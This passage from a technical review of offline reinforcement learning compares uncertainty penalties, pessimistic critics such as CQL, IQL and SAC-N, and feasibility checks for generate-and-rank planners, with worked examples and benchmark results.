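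Errors also tended to appear as brief spikes, and a rollout could then return to states where the model was accurate. Lu, Ball and colleagues therefore tried longer rollouts with larger penalties. They tuned the rollout length, the number of networks, the uncertainty measure and λ for each dataset, and the average score rose from 34.2 for their own run of MOPO to 65.2. Some of the best settings used rollouts of more than 40 steps, whereas MOPO had used at most five. A single configuration for all datasets, with 20-step rollouts and automatic adjustment of λ, averaged 49.0. A soft penalty can therefore score about as well as MOReL, but reaching that score required tuning against results in the simulator.

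### Failure with a perfect model

If these penalties work by correcting for model error, a perfect model should need no penalty and give the best results. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* by replacing the learned dynamics with the real simulator and keeping everything else the same. Uncertainty about the dynamics is then zero, so MOPO, MOReL and the more recent MOBILE all reduce to the same unpenalised algorithm.

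| Dataset | MOBILE, learned dynamics | Same procedure, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium | 74.6 | 72.2 |
| HalfCheetah mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 |
| Hopper medium | 106.6 | 17.2 |
| Hopper mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 |
| Walker2d medium | 87.7 | 7.2 |
| Walker2d mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 |

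Sims and colleagues write that existing methods completely fail under these conditions. This is true for five of the nine datasets, but two of the HalfCheetah scores barely changed.

Their explanation is that the rollouts are too short. Consider a corridor of numbered squares in which the recordings cover squares 1 to 10. Rollouts start from recorded squares, last five steps and move at most one square per step, so they can reach square 15 only on the last step. The training data then contain the move from 14 to 15 but no action from 15. The critic's target for that move includes its own estimate of the best value at square 15, which no update corrects. Suppose the corridor contains no reward, but the network happens to give square 15 a value of 10. Training then raises the value of square 14 to 9.9 and, a few updates later, that of square 10 to 9.5. The policy starts to head for square 15,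 which brings more of these targets into the training data. Neural networks also tend to give neighbouring squares similar values, so raising the value of square 14 can also raise that of square 15, which makes the next targets higher still.

Sims and colleagues call states like square 15 *edge-of-reach*. The mechanism resembles Fujimoto and colleagues' extrapolation error, except that the training data is missing whole states instead of individual actions.

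Two further results support this account. When Sims and colleagues trained in a learned model without a penalty, the critic's values rose above 10¹⁰. With γ = 0.99, values that high would require rewards of around 10⁸ per step, but the imagined rewards averaged less than 5 and closely matched the real ones. They also built a two-dimensional environment with known dynamics in which the standard procedure failed. Supplying the correct values only at edge-of-reach states, which made up 0.4% of the states used in training, fixed the problem.

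On this view, the older penalties worked partly by accident, because the networks' predictions differ more in states further from the recordings, and edge-of-reach states tend to lie there too. The evidence for that overlap is weaker than the rest, as MOPO's penalty correlated at only 0.27 to 0.49 with the disagreement between critics that Sims and colleagues use to detect these states.

Sims and colleagues replaced the dynamics penalty with a pessimistic critic, which the next section examines. Over the same nine datasets, their method averaged 93.8 with learned dynamics and 96.0 with the true dynamics. They point out that learned models are already very accurate on these benchmarks, so model error could matter more elsewhere. On tasks where the agent sees only images, keeping a dynamics penalty alongside the pessimistic critic improved their results. The impossible routes in AntMaze are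 another case of model error.

The experiment also kept the rollouts short. Rollouts are usually kept short to limit the build-up of model error, but a perfect simulator has no model error, so the obvious change would be to make them longer.

### Learning from the worse outcomes

Park and Lee's method, lower-expectile Q-learning (LEQ), has no explicit uncertainty penalty. It simulates rollouts with different networks from the ensemble and trains the critic to give more weight to rollouts whose return is below its current estimate. The squared error is weighted by 1 − τ for these rollouts and by τ for those above the estimate. With τ = 0.5 the critic learns the average return, and with a smaller τ it learns a value closer to the worst outcomes.

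In the earlier example, three networks predict that the ball passes through the wall, for a return of 0.83, and two predict that it gets stuck, for a return of 0. With τ = 0.1, the critic converges to 0.12, well below the detour's 0.37. If all five networks predict that the ball passes through, every rollout returns 0.83 and the critic converges to 0.83 too. LEQ therefore fails to penalise errors that all the networks share, as does a disagreement penalty. It would also undervalue a plan that really does succeed 60% of the time, because the loss doesn't distinguish chance failures from model error.

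LEQ's other main change is to learn from rollouts of up to ten steps, combining returns of different lengths. On eight AntMaze datasets its success rates added up to 470 out of 800, while MOBILE scored 0 on all eight. Most of that difference comes from factors other than the treatment of uncertainty. Park and Lee reimplemented MOBILE with several of LEQ's technical changes and got a total of 14. Reducing the weight on imagined data in the critic's loss from 0.95 to 0.25 then raised the total to 213. In a closer comparison, they replaced the expectile loss in LEQ with MOBILE's penalty and kept the multi-step returns. The total was 339 with the penalty and 462 with the expectile loss.

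The Trajectory Transformer, which searches through sequences from a learned generator, had a slightly higher total of 495. LEQ did better on the two largest mazes, where it scored a combined 82 against the Trajectory Transformer's 53.

LEQ did best with 10-step rollouts. Its total score was 470, compared with 405 at 5 steps and 371 at 15, where it failed completely on the two largest mazes. Longer rollouts depend less on the critic's estimate at the end but accumulate more model error.

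### Long rollouts without a penalty

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman et al., 2025) argues that a penalty can be unnecessary if the rollouts are long enough. When a critic learns from an H-step rollout, its estimate of the final state's value has weight γ^H in the target. With γ = 0.99, that weight is 0.95 for 5 steps, 0.53 for 64 and 0.006 for 512. An error in that estimate therefore has little effect on the target when the rollout is very long.

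Their method, NEUBAY, treats each of 100 networks as a possible version of the real environment. Each rollout uses one network throughout, and the policy has a memory, so it can learn to infer which version it is in and adjust. Ni and colleagues illustrate the benefit with two slot machines. The recordings cover only machine A, which pays out half the time. With a large enough penalty, the agent always plays A. NEUBAY instead tries B briefly and keeps whichever pays more, which loses a little if B is worse and gains a lot if B is better. But the agent must be able to experiment safely once it is in use, and Ni and colleagues suggest restoring the penalty where safety is critical.

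NEUBAY still uses ensemble disagreement, but only to decide when to stop a rollout. It stops when disagreement exceeds the highest level found in the recorded data, and it applies no penalty for stopping. On most tasks, the longest rollouts ran for 256 to 1,000 steps. Normalising the networks' internal activations kept their predictions from growing out of control over that many steps.

Ni and colleagues also tried stopping rollouts earlier, by lowering the threshold so that 10% of the recorded transitions would exceed it. The average score on D4RL's walking and running tasks fell from 80.1 to 22.5, and the critic's values became far too high. This fits Sims and colleagues' account, because more rollouts then ended at states whose values had to come from the critic.

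Ni and colleagues also added a penalty to NEUBAY and varied its strength. They scaled disagreement so that it averaged 1 across the recorded transitions.

| Benchmark | λ = 0 | λ = 0.04 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL walking and running (12 tasks) | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| NeoRL walking and running (9 tasks) | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
| D4RL robot hand (3 tasks) | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
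| AntMaze (4 tasks) | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

The other settings came from tuning without a penalty, which gives λ = 0 an advantage, but the drop on AntMaze is still striking. It may come from the penalty on ordinary steps, as in the example where a large λ made it best to do nothing. At λ = 0.04, the discounted penalties on a 100-step route through average transitions add up to 2.5, while a reward of 1 at the end is worth only 0.37. The robot would then do better to stand still if it can find a spot where the networks agree more closely.

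Some methods still outperform NEUBAY on average. It averaged 80.1 on D4RL's walking and running tasks, while the best method with a penalty averaged 83.6. Over all six AntMaze datasets it averaged 28.8, far below LEQ's 64.9. It set the highest average score on 7 of 33 datasets, and three of those gains were statistically significant.

NEUBAY's performance depended heavily on the kind of data. It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 datasets with poor recorded behaviour, and on 5 of 7 with moderately good behaviour and fairly wide coverage. It was among the best on only 3 of the 15 datasets with reasonable behaviour but narrow coverage. Adding a penalty sometimes made up for the narrow coverage. On Hopper medium, one of the narrow datasets, it raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. On other narrow datasets the penalised version still fell short of the best methods, and the tasks that gained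 most each needed a different λ.

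## Does making the critic pessimistic help?

Penalties on a learned dynamics model do not change how the critic extrapolates, and many planners have no such model. A more direct remedy is to lower the critic's estimates where the dataset gives little evidence. Researchers developed the main ways of doing this for bootstrapped Q-functions, whose training targets use a maximum over actions that may not appear in the dataset. These methods can greatly reduce the errors that this maximum creates, but a critic that ranks whole plans also has other errors.

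### Lowering the values of unrecorded actions

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, added a penalty to the usual training loss. Their method, conservative Q-learning (CQL), minimises

α E[log Σ_a exp Q(s, a) − Σ_a π_β(a | s) Q(s, a)] + ½ E[(Q(s, a) − y)²]

Here y is the ordinary bootstrapped target, π_β(a | s) is the fraction of recorded actions in state s that are a, and α sets the strength of the pessimism. The first term in the square brackets is a smooth approximation of the highest value in the state. The penalty is therefore roughly the gap between the highest value and the average value of the recorded actions, and training shrinks this gap by lowering the former and raising the latter.

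To see the effect on one action, let μ(a | s) be exp Q(s, a) divided by the sum of exp Q over all actions in that state. Actions with high values have a large μ. The slope of the penalty with respect to Q(s, a) is α(μ − π_β), so training lowers the value of an action whose μ exceeds its share of the recordings and raises the value of one whose μ falls short. For a recorded action, the penalty and the ordinary loss balance at

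Q(s, a) = y − α (μ(a | s) / π_β(a | s) − 1)

An action with no recordings has no target to hold its value up, so the penalty keeps lowering it.

Kumar and colleagues prove that with a large enough α, the critic's average value under the learned policy is at most the policy's true value. Individual actions can still have values that are too high, because the penalty raises the values of actions that are common in the data. Removing the second term in the brackets gives a lower bound for every action, but makes the critic much more pessimistic. Kumar and colleagues prove these results for tables, linear functions and some neural networks, and leave deep networks in general to future work.

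In practice, CQL did underestimate returns. On a Hopper dataset that mixes medium and expert behaviour, its predicted return was 43 below the true one, compared with 151 below for the simpler version and about 24,000 above for the lowest estimate from 20 ordinary critics. CQL also learned well from data of mixed quality. On three datasets that combined random and expert behaviour, it scored 92.5, 91.1 and 110.5, while the best other method on each scored 53.0, 2.7 and 11.1.

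### Leaving unrecorded actions out of training

Implicit Q-learning (IQL), whose critic ranked actions in several of the experiments above, avoids the problem by never using the value of an unrecorded action in a training target. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, train two functions. The first, V(s), minimises

E[|τ − 1(u < 0)| u²], with u = Q(s, a) − V(s)

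over recorded states and actions. This is the expectile loss that Park and Lee used with a small τ to learn from bad outcomes. IQL uses a large τ, so V(s) moves towards the best recorded actions. The second function, Q(s, a), then learns from the target r + γ V(s′) with an ordinary squared error.

Suppose one in ten recorded actions in a state is worth 1 and the others are worth 0. V(s) is then 0.10 at τ = 0.5 (the average), 0.21 at τ = 0.7, 0.50 at τ = 0.9 and 0.92 at τ = 0.99. As τ approaches 1, V(s) approaches the value of the best recorded action. IQL is therefore optimistic about recorded actions and excludes unrecorded ones.

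IQL uses two functions, Q and V, to separate the effect of an action from the effect of chance. If a single function applied the expectile to r + γ V(s′), a poor action that once happened to lead to a good state would receive a high value. IQL instead fits Q to an average over the possible next states, then fits V with the expectile, which gives more weight to better actions.

On the six AntMaze datasets, which require stitching, Kostrikov and colleagues report success rates that add up to 378.0 for IQL and 303.6 for CQL. A method that learns the behaviour policy's values and improves on them only once totalled 125.3. On nine walking and running datasets, CQL scored slightly higher, with 698.5 to IQL's 692.4. A τ very close to 1 makes training harder, and *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) found that setting it too high cut IQL's total return by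 16.2%.

IQL trains the critic without evaluating actions outside the dataset, but a planner may later use that critic to rank such actions. IQL does nothing to lower their values, whereas CQL does, at least in recorded states. This difference may help explain why ranking with an IQL critic became less successful on Cube-Double with more than four candidates.

Lin and colleagues argue that a planner needs less protection from its critic's errors if a generator trained only by imitation supplies the candidates, because most candidates will be close to the data. They tested this by ranking candidates with a plain Q-learning critic that had no safeguard against actions missing from the data. Ranking still worked, averaging about 61% success over their 30 tasks, compared with 68.5% with the IQL critic, which has such a safeguard. The IQL critic was 17 or 18 points ahead on HumanoidMaze and Cube-Double,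 while the plain critic was slightly ahead on AntMaze and Puzzle.

They suggest that IQL did worse on Puzzle because its expectile narrows the gap between rare excellent actions and ordinary ones. The example above shows how this could happen, since even at τ = 0.9 the state is worth only half as much as its best action. But the two critics scored 87% and 84% on Puzzle, with spreads of six and seven points, so they may not really differ. The paper's 212.8% improvement is relative to a policy trained by IQL, which succeeded 28% of the time, not to ranking with an IQL critic.

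### Taking the lowest of several estimates

A third method trains several critics and uses their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, used the lowest of the critics' values in every training target:

y = r + γ min_i Q_i(s′, a′)

If the critics' errors are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, the lowest of M estimates is on average m_M σ below the mean, where m_M is the expected maximum from the optimizer's curse. This gap is 0.56σ for two critics, 1.54σ for ten and 3.04σ for 500. So taking the minimum is similar to subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation, and *Q-Ensemble for Offline RL* (2022) describes it as a lower confidence bound on the value.

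SAC-N beat earlier algorithms on D4RL by a large margin, but it needed up to 500 critics on some datasets. Correlated errors are a likely reason. Critics trained on the same recordings tend to extrapolate alike, and if their errors have correlation 0.9, the lowest of 500 is only 0.96σ below the mean. The lowest of four independent critics would be slightly further below it. An, Moon and colleagues therefore added a loss term that makes the critics differ, which reduced the number needed by up to 90%. According to *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this diversity also improved the uncertainty estimates. The pessimistic critic that restored performance in Sims and colleagues' experiments also used the minimum of an ensemble.

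The other common formula is the mean minus k standard deviations. In the earlier example, the plan with a score of 4 and an error of 2 was worse than the plan with a score of 3 and an error of 0.5. With k = 0.5, their adjusted scores are 3.0 and 2.75, so the worse plan still ranks higher. The order reverses only when k exceeds two thirds.

Kim and colleagues used ten critics with k = 0.5, which is about as pessimistic as taking the lower of two independent estimates. Their training targets used the next action the robot had actually taken, rather than a maximum over actions, which could have inflated the values. Yet MolmoAct2's success collapsed when they used this score to rank its actions. A larger k would have penalized actions more heavily when the critics disagreed about them. But all ten critics learned from the same attempts, and if they shared the harmful preference, raising k would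 not have removed it.

### What pessimism can guarantee

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, explain why pessimism should help. Let ι(s, a) be the correct one-step target for the critic (the expected reward plus the critic's own value for the next state) minus the critic's value for (s, a). It is negative where the critic's value is too high. Over a task of H steps, the return that the learned policy π̂ loses compared with the best policy π* is

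loss = −Σ_h E_π̂[ι(s_h, a_h)] + Σ_h E_π*[ι(s_h, a_h)] + optimisation error

The first sum, which Jin and colleagues call *spurious correlation*, adds up the overestimates along the learned policy's path. The policy and the estimates come from the same data, so the policy tends to go where the estimates happen to be too high. The second sum, *intrinsic uncertainty*, follows the best policy's path, which does not depend on the estimates. The optimisation error is zero or less if the learned policy always takes the action with the highest value.

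Now suppose that Γ(s, a) is at least as large as the error in the estimated target for every state and action. If the critic subtracts Γ from each estimate, no value is above its correct target, and none is more than 2Γ below it. The first sum then cannot add to the loss, which leaves

loss ≤ 2 Σ_h E_π*[Γ(s_h, a_h)]

Only the uncertainty along the best policy's path remains, so the data need not cover bad policies. The same argument works with any other policy in place of π*. A pessimistic agent should therefore do nearly as well as the best policy that the data cover thoroughly.

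A single decision illustrates the bound. Suppose one action is worth 1 and has 10,000 recordings, while 50 others are worth 0.5 and have one recording each. Each recorded reward has a random error with standard deviation 1. The highest of the 50 single rewards averages 2.75, so an agent that picks the action with the highest average reward will almost certainly choose a worse one. If it first subtracts three standard errors from each average, the estimate for the well-recorded action falls by 0.03 and the others fall by 3. The agent then chooses correctly for about 99% of datasets, and when the error bounds hold, its loss is at most 0.06. But if the best action also has only one recording, the bound on the loss rises to 6, which is too large to be useful here.

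No algorithm can remove this second kind of loss, because the data lack the necessary information. The guarantee also requires a valid Γ, which *False Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines as one that, with high probability, bounds the error for every state and action at every round of training. The paper proposes using a bootstrapped ensemble to meet this condition. With neural networks, meeting it is the same difficulty that MOPO faced.

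### From single actions to whole plans

If a plan passes through a wall forty steps ahead, that crossing does not affect the Q-function's score for the first action, because Q(s, a) predicts what will follow action a in the real environment. A plan critic, however, scores the states in the plan as though the agent had reached them, including those on the far side of the wall.

If the plan critic is trained on recorded returns, its targets contain no values of actions other than those recorded, so IQL and the minimum in SAC-N's targets have nothing to correct. It can still greatly overrate a route through a wall, as in the earlier maze example.

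Training several plan critics and penalising their disagreement is easy, but it helps only if they disagree enough. Suppose they score the route through the wall at −18 on average with a standard deviation of 2, and the 100-step detour at −63 with a standard deviation of 1. If the penalty is k times the standard deviation, the route through the wall keeps the higher adjusted score until k exceeds 45. A penalty that large would outweigh almost every real difference between plans. The critics agree because each has learned from every recorded trip that early arrival means a high return.

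A designer could adapt CQL to planning by sampling plans from the generator, lowering the scores of those the critic rates highest, and raising the scores of recorded trajectories. Scores for wall crossings would fall because none appear in the recordings, but so would the score of a feasible, unrecorded shortcut across an open room. CQL's original penalty is narrower because it compares actions only at recorded states. Kumar and colleagues chose this because training a Q-function never uses the value of any other state, but a planner can use such values when its generator produces an unrecorded state.

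### When pessimism goes too far

CQL's penalty depends on how common an action is, even when the data leave no doubt about its value. Suppose that an agent makes a single choice between an action with 90% of the recordings and a reward of 0.5, and an action with 10% of the recordings and a reward of 1. There are enough recordings to know both rewards exactly. In Kumar and colleagues' analysis, CQL chooses the policy π that maximises the return minus

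α Σ_a π(a | s) (π(a | s) / π_β(a | s) − 1)

*Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) identifies the sum as the Pearson chi-squared divergence between the two policies. In this example, the resulting policy takes the better action with probability 0.1 + 0.0225/α, capped at 1. That probability is 100% at α = 0.02, 32.5% at α = 0.1 and 12% at α = 1.

The same paper varied the share of random behaviour in datasets that mixed random and expert behaviour, for two simulated robots. CQL's performance fell as the random share rose. The formula predicts this when good actions become rarer, but a dataset with fewer expert examples would also be harder for other methods.

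Lin and colleagues varied α on Cube-Double. They trained a policy against each CQL critic and measured its drift much as they had on AntSoccer, by the share of its actions outside the cloned policy's 95% region. This share was lowest at α = 2, but success peaked at α = 10. Beyond 10, success declined and the actions came no closer to those of the cloned policy. The exact optima are uncertain because the sweep covered only selected values of α and the measure of drift is approximate. Still, the results suggest that choosing α by closeness to the data may not produce the most successful policy.

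They attribute the decline to a penalty so strong that it lowers all the values and squeezes them together. Squeezing does harm if the critic's random errors stay the same size while the real differences shrink. Two actions whose values differ by 1 are easy to tell apart when errors are around 0.2, but not after the gap has shrunk to 0.1. Without those errors, squeezing would not affect which action is chosen, as long as it kept the values in the same order.

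### Rewarding some unfamiliar actions

A critic that lowers its value estimates for all actions outside the data will miss improvements if some of those actions are good. *Taming OOD Actions for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Yan and Zhao, 2025) proposes judging each action by the state it leads to. Its method, ADAC, predicts the next state with a learned dynamics model and scores that state with a value function trained on recorded transitions. ADAC scores 25 actions sampled from a model of the behaviour policy in the same way, and sets a threshold at a chosen quantile of their scores. The critic's training target then includes a bonus for actions that score above the threshold and a penalty for those below it.

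| D4RL tasks | CQL | IQL | DQL | ADAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running (9) | 77.6 | 77.0 | 88.0 | 91.2 |
| AntMaze (6) | 50.6 | 63.0 | 69.6 | 80.6 |
| Robot hand (2) | 31.2 | 54.4 | 65.1 | 77.5 |
| Kitchen (3) | 48.2 | 53.3 | 69.0 | 73.8 |

ADAC outscores CQL, but the two also use different kinds of policy, so the gap can't be attributed to CQL's blanket pessimism alone. DQL is a closer comparison because ADAC without its bonus and penalty reduces to DQL. Both train a diffusion policy to imitate the data while raising the critic's score. Adding the bonus and penalty improved results by 3.2 points on walking and running and 11.0 on AntMaze. However, DQL's critic has no blanket penalty on unrecorded actions, so this comparison shows the benefit of judging actions individually, but not how much penalising them all hurts performance.

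Chen and colleagues also built a maze in which the shortest route takes about 142 steps. They collected 853 successful trips that went around the obstacles through three corridors, and each took at least 175 steps. After training, many of ADAC's 300 test trips followed a straight path to the goal that none of the collected trips had taken, while DQL's mostly kept to the three corridors.

*Beyond Penalization* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured the harm from a uniform penalty more directly. Its method, DOSER, adds noise to an action, uses a diffusion model trained on recorded actions to remove the noise, and measures how far the result is from the original. A large error marks the action as unfamiliar. DOSER then predicts the next state. If that state is familiar and at least as valuable as the state predicted for the best of ten actions resembling the recorded ones, the critic's training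 raises the action's value. Otherwise, training pulls the value towards the lowest possible return.

DOSER averaged 93.2 on the nine walking and running datasets, compared with 77.6 for CQL. When Wang and colleagues kept the detector but penalised every unfamiliar action, the average was still 91.6. Penalising only the harmful ones raised it to 92.1, and adding the bonus raised it to 93.2. The full method improved most over the uniform penalty on HalfCheetah mixed, from 58.8 to 63.0. On these tasks, treating all unfamiliar actions alike lowered the average only slightly once the detector was good. Most of CQL's deficit must have other causes, such as less precise detection or the rest of the training method.

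Both methods depend on a learned dynamics model, so thin walls could again cause errors. If the model predicts that a push into a wall leads to a familiar and valuable place on the other side, ADAC and DOSER would both reward the push. ADAC nevertheless scored 86.5 and 88.7 on the two medium AntMaze datasets, where Park and Lee had seen this failure. It may have been less prone to the failure because it predicts only one step ahead and its policy also imitates the recordings.

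The best degree of pessimism also differed between datasets. ADAC did better with a lower bonus threshold on AntMaze and a higher one on walking and running tasks. DOSER needed a stronger penalty on narrow datasets and a weaker one on varied datasets, where a strong penalty would suppress useful actions.

### Right behaviour from wrong rewards

Pessimism can also produce good behaviour when the critic has learned the wrong goal. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* reports that offline agents often perform well on standard benchmarks even if their training rewards are zero everywhere or the negative of the true rewards. It attributes this to two factors together. Pessimism gives the agent an incentive to stay where the data continue, which the paper calls a *survival instinct*, and the data are biased towards good behaviour.

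Suppose that a walking robot receives no reward, and that a pessimistic critic subtracts 1 for every step spent outside the data. Some recordings end when the robot falls after 50 steps, and others show it walking for 1,000. With γ = 0.99, the total discounted penalty is about 60 if the robot follows a short recording and then leaves the data, and almost zero if it follows a long one. The robot therefore learns to keep walking, even though it is never rewarded for walking.

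This makes benchmark scores harder to interpret. A pessimistic agent can score well by staying close to good recordings, even if its critic cannot distinguish better actions from worse ones. A generate-and-rank planner already gets much of this benefit from a generator that imitates the data. It still needs the critic to correctly rank candidates that all resemble the data, and a pessimistic agent's high score is weak evidence that its critic can do so.

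## Does a separate feasibility check help?

A pessimistic critic tends to assign low values to new shortcuts as well as to paths through walls. Another remedy leaves the critic unchanged and adds a feasibility score, which measures how closely a plan follows the dynamics. The planner can then search for the highest-value plan among those the agent can carry out.

The recordings are well suited to training this second score because every recorded transition shows where an action leads, and a researcher can create counterexamples by swapping in an action from a different moment. A critic trained on recorded returns has no such counterexamples. Separate scores also avoid the conflict that Lu and colleagues (2026) see in using one critic both to find good plans and to reject impossible ones.

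### Comparing a plan with a prediction

Self-supervised Action Gating with Energies (SAGE), a method by Lu and colleagues, adds a feasibility check to the generate-and-rank planner Diffusion Veteran without retraining its generator or critic. The check consists of an encoder and a predictor, neither of which uses rewards. The encoder turns each state into a latent, a list of 256 numbers. To train it, Lu and colleagues hide parts of a run of 16 recorded states and have a separate network predict the latent of a state up to five steps later. They then freeze the encoder and train the predictor, f, which takes a latent and an action and outputs the next latent.

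A predictor can do fairly well while ignoring the action, because most states change little in one step. Lu and colleagues therefore also swap actions between training examples and penalise the predictor if its error stays small. This penalty had an effect only in the first ten or so training steps.

When the planner has generated its candidates, SAGE computes an *energy* for each plan from its first K transitions:

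E(τ) = (1/K) Σ_{k=0}^{K−1} ‖f(z_k, a_k) − z_{k+1}‖₁

Here z_k is the latent of the k-th planned state, a_k is the action that the inverse dynamics model infers for that step, and the double bars stand for the sum of absolute differences. The energy is low if each action should lead to roughly the next planned state. The planner discards the 20% of candidates with the highest energy and chooses the remaining plan with the largest J − λE. With the paper's settings of N = 50, K = 10 and λ = 0.1, it discards 10 plans and ranks the other 40.

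For a plan that runs through a wall, the inverse dynamics model outputs a push towards the wall. If the predictor has learned that the ball stops there, its prediction is far from the planned state on the other side, and the energy is high. Unlike a penalty on ensemble disagreement, this check works with a single network. But if the predictor has wrongly learned that the ball passes through, its prediction matches the plan and the energy stays low. Every network in Park and Lee's ensemble made this mistake in AntMaze.

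### How accurate the check has to be

In the earlier toy case, one plan in a hundred was infeasible. Infeasible plans had a true value of −5 but always outscored the feasible ones. Suppose the planner first discards the 20% of plans with the highest energy. AUROC, a common measure of a check's accuracy, is the probability that a random infeasible plan has a higher energy than a random feasible one. Suppose also that energies are normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, and are unrelated to the critic's scores. Then about 9% of infeasible plans survive the filter at an AUROC of 0.94, and about 0.7% at 0.99.

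| Check | Expected true value, N = 50 | Expected true value, N = 500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.61 | −4.95 |
| AUROC 0.94 | 1.85 | 0.15 |
| AUROC 0.99 | 2.14 | 2.69 |
| Perfect | 2.16 | 2.97 |

Even an imperfect check helps a lot here. Filtering leaves fewer plans to choose from, but choosing from 40 feasible plans instead of 50 lowers the expected value of the best one only from 2.25 to 2.16. However, even when the check has an AUROC of 0.94, the planner still does worse with 500 candidates than with 50. An imperfect check delays the decline, much as a better generator does.

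A filter that always discards the same share of candidates can also leave infeasible ones in. If 30% of the candidates next to a thin wall cross it, an average of 15 out of 50 are infeasible, and discarding ten cannot remove all 15. Only the λE term then penalizes the infeasible candidates that remain, and Lu and colleagues chose λ to make that term a modest correction.

### What the energy detects

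To test the energy, Lu and colleagues took recorded episodes and shuffled the actions within a short window, so that they no longer matched the states. The energy rose sharply inside the window. It separated shuffled from unshuffled steps with an AUROC of 0.98 on Kitchen and on walking and running tasks, 0.99 on Maze2D, and 0.94 on AntMaze.

These results show that the energy responds to actions that don't fit their outcomes, but they give little evidence about whether it detects walls. In a similar test, Lu and colleagues compared how well SAGE and simpler models distinguish real transitions from ones with swapped actions. On Maze2D, linear regression scored 0.991 and SAGE scored 0.993, even though a linear model cannot represent a wall, because it predicts the same effect for a push wherever the ball is. SAGE's advantage was much larger on Kitchen (0.987 against 0.834) and AntMaze (0.940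 against 0.825), but those tests also used swapped actions, not impossible routes.

### Gains from checking finished plans

Across 18 D4RL tasks, SAGE raised the average score from 95.59 to 97.69, a gain of 2.10 points (95% confidence interval 1.42 to 2.78). It added 6.8% to the planner's running time. The average gain was 1.59 on walking and running tasks, 3.75 on Kitchen and 2.90 on AntMaze. On Maze2D it was 1.47, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.152). The largest gain on any dataset, from 90.0 to 96.6, was on a Kitchen task, which has no maze walls for a plan to pass through. SAGE may therefore help mainly by avoiding small mismatches between planned movements and what the robot can do.

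Lu and colleagues attribute the small Maze2D gain to a ceiling, since the planner already scored well on the two smaller mazes. SAGE scored 137.9 and 150.8 on those mazes, but Wang and Tsuruoka's planner scored 159.3 and 176.9. Higher scores are therefore possible, even if this generator and critic could not reach them.

The confidence intervals come from resampling 500 evaluation episodes per task, so they do not cover the variation from retraining the networks. Lu and colleagues report no repeated training runs. Both versions of the planner use the same generator and critic, so an unusually good generator could not produce the gain by itself. But the gain might be larger or smaller with a newly trained encoder and predictor, or with a different generator. This uncertainty matters because the average gain is only two points.

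Wang and Tsuruoka used a much simpler check. Their Shortcut Trajectory Planning (STP) ranks plans by

V(τ) − 5 Ψ(τ)

where V is the critic's score and Ψ penalises overlap with the maze walls. On the large maze, the penalty raised the score from 181.9 to 215.1, a difference of about six standard errors. On the two smaller mazes the changes, from 158.5 to 159.3 and from 175.4 to 176.9, were well within the noise. Without the penalty, the ball could still reach the goal in the large maze, but it took a more winding route, hit walls and slid along them.

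Since nothing else changed, this is good evidence that choosing plans through walls lowers this planner's score by about 33 points on the large maze. Wang and Tsuruoka supplied the positions of the walls, which are not part of the states in the recordings, so the result is not evidence that an agent can learn to recognise such plans. It is closer to an estimate of how much a correct check would improve the score.

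The penalty may also help more in this planner than in others. STP starts each new plan from a mixture of 30% previous plan and 70% noise, which keeps successive plans consistent. This *warm start* raised the Maze2D average from 150.8 to 183.8, a larger gain than the penalty's (171.9 to 183.8). But a planner that reuses its last plan could also keep reusing a path through a wall, and the penalty would then prevent a mistake that the warm start prolongs. Wang and Tsuruoka tested the penalty only with the warm start on.

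### Correcting plans during generation

A check on finished plans can only reject candidates, so it doesn't help if all 50 cross the wall. Other methods correct plans while the generator is still removing noise.

Lee and colleagues use the generator itself to recognise bad plans. They add noise to a finished plan, let the diffusion model remove it, and measure how far the result is from the original. The average distance over several noise samples is the *restoration gap*:

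gap(τ) = E‖τ − restore(τ + noise)‖₂

The model should restore a familiar plan to something close to the original but pull an impossible one towards plans it has learned, leaving a larger gap between the original and restored versions. Among Diffuser's plans in the large maze, those that crossed walls did tend to have larger gaps. DOSER later applied a similar test to single actions.

Lee and colleagues prove that a suitable threshold on the gap can keep both kinds of classification error rare. However, the proof assumes that the size of the diffusion model's estimated gradient of log-probability already separates the two groups, staying below a limit for all feasible plans and well above it for all infeasible ones.

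Computing the gap at every denoising step would be slow, so they train a network G to predict it and add its gradient to the usual guidance. Each step then moves the plan in the direction

∇J(τ) − β ∇G(τ)

towards a higher predicted return and a smaller predicted gap. Besides the maze results below, this raised Diffuser's average from 75.3 to 81.2 on walking and running, and from 48.8 to 58.2 on tasks where a robot arm stacks blocks.

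Lee and Choi correct errors in the guidance instead of adding another learned score. Diffuser's return predictor learns the average return of the plans that a noisy sample could become, but exact guidance requires the logarithm of the average of exp(return). If a sample is equally likely to become a plan worth 0 or one worth 4, the predictor learns 2, while the exact value is 3.3. Lee and Choi prove that for some noisy samples the resulting error in the gradient grows at least as fast as √d, where d is the number of values in the plan, so the error can be especially large in long plans for robots with many joints.

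Their method, Local Manifold Approximation and Projection (LoMAP), needs no training. After every guided step it does the following:

1. It estimates the finished plan from the current noisy sample.
2. It finds the 5 to 20 recorded trajectories most similar to that estimate.
3. It adds noise to those trajectories to match the current step.
4. It finds the main directions in which they vary, enough to explain 99% of the variance, and projects the sample onto the space those directions span.

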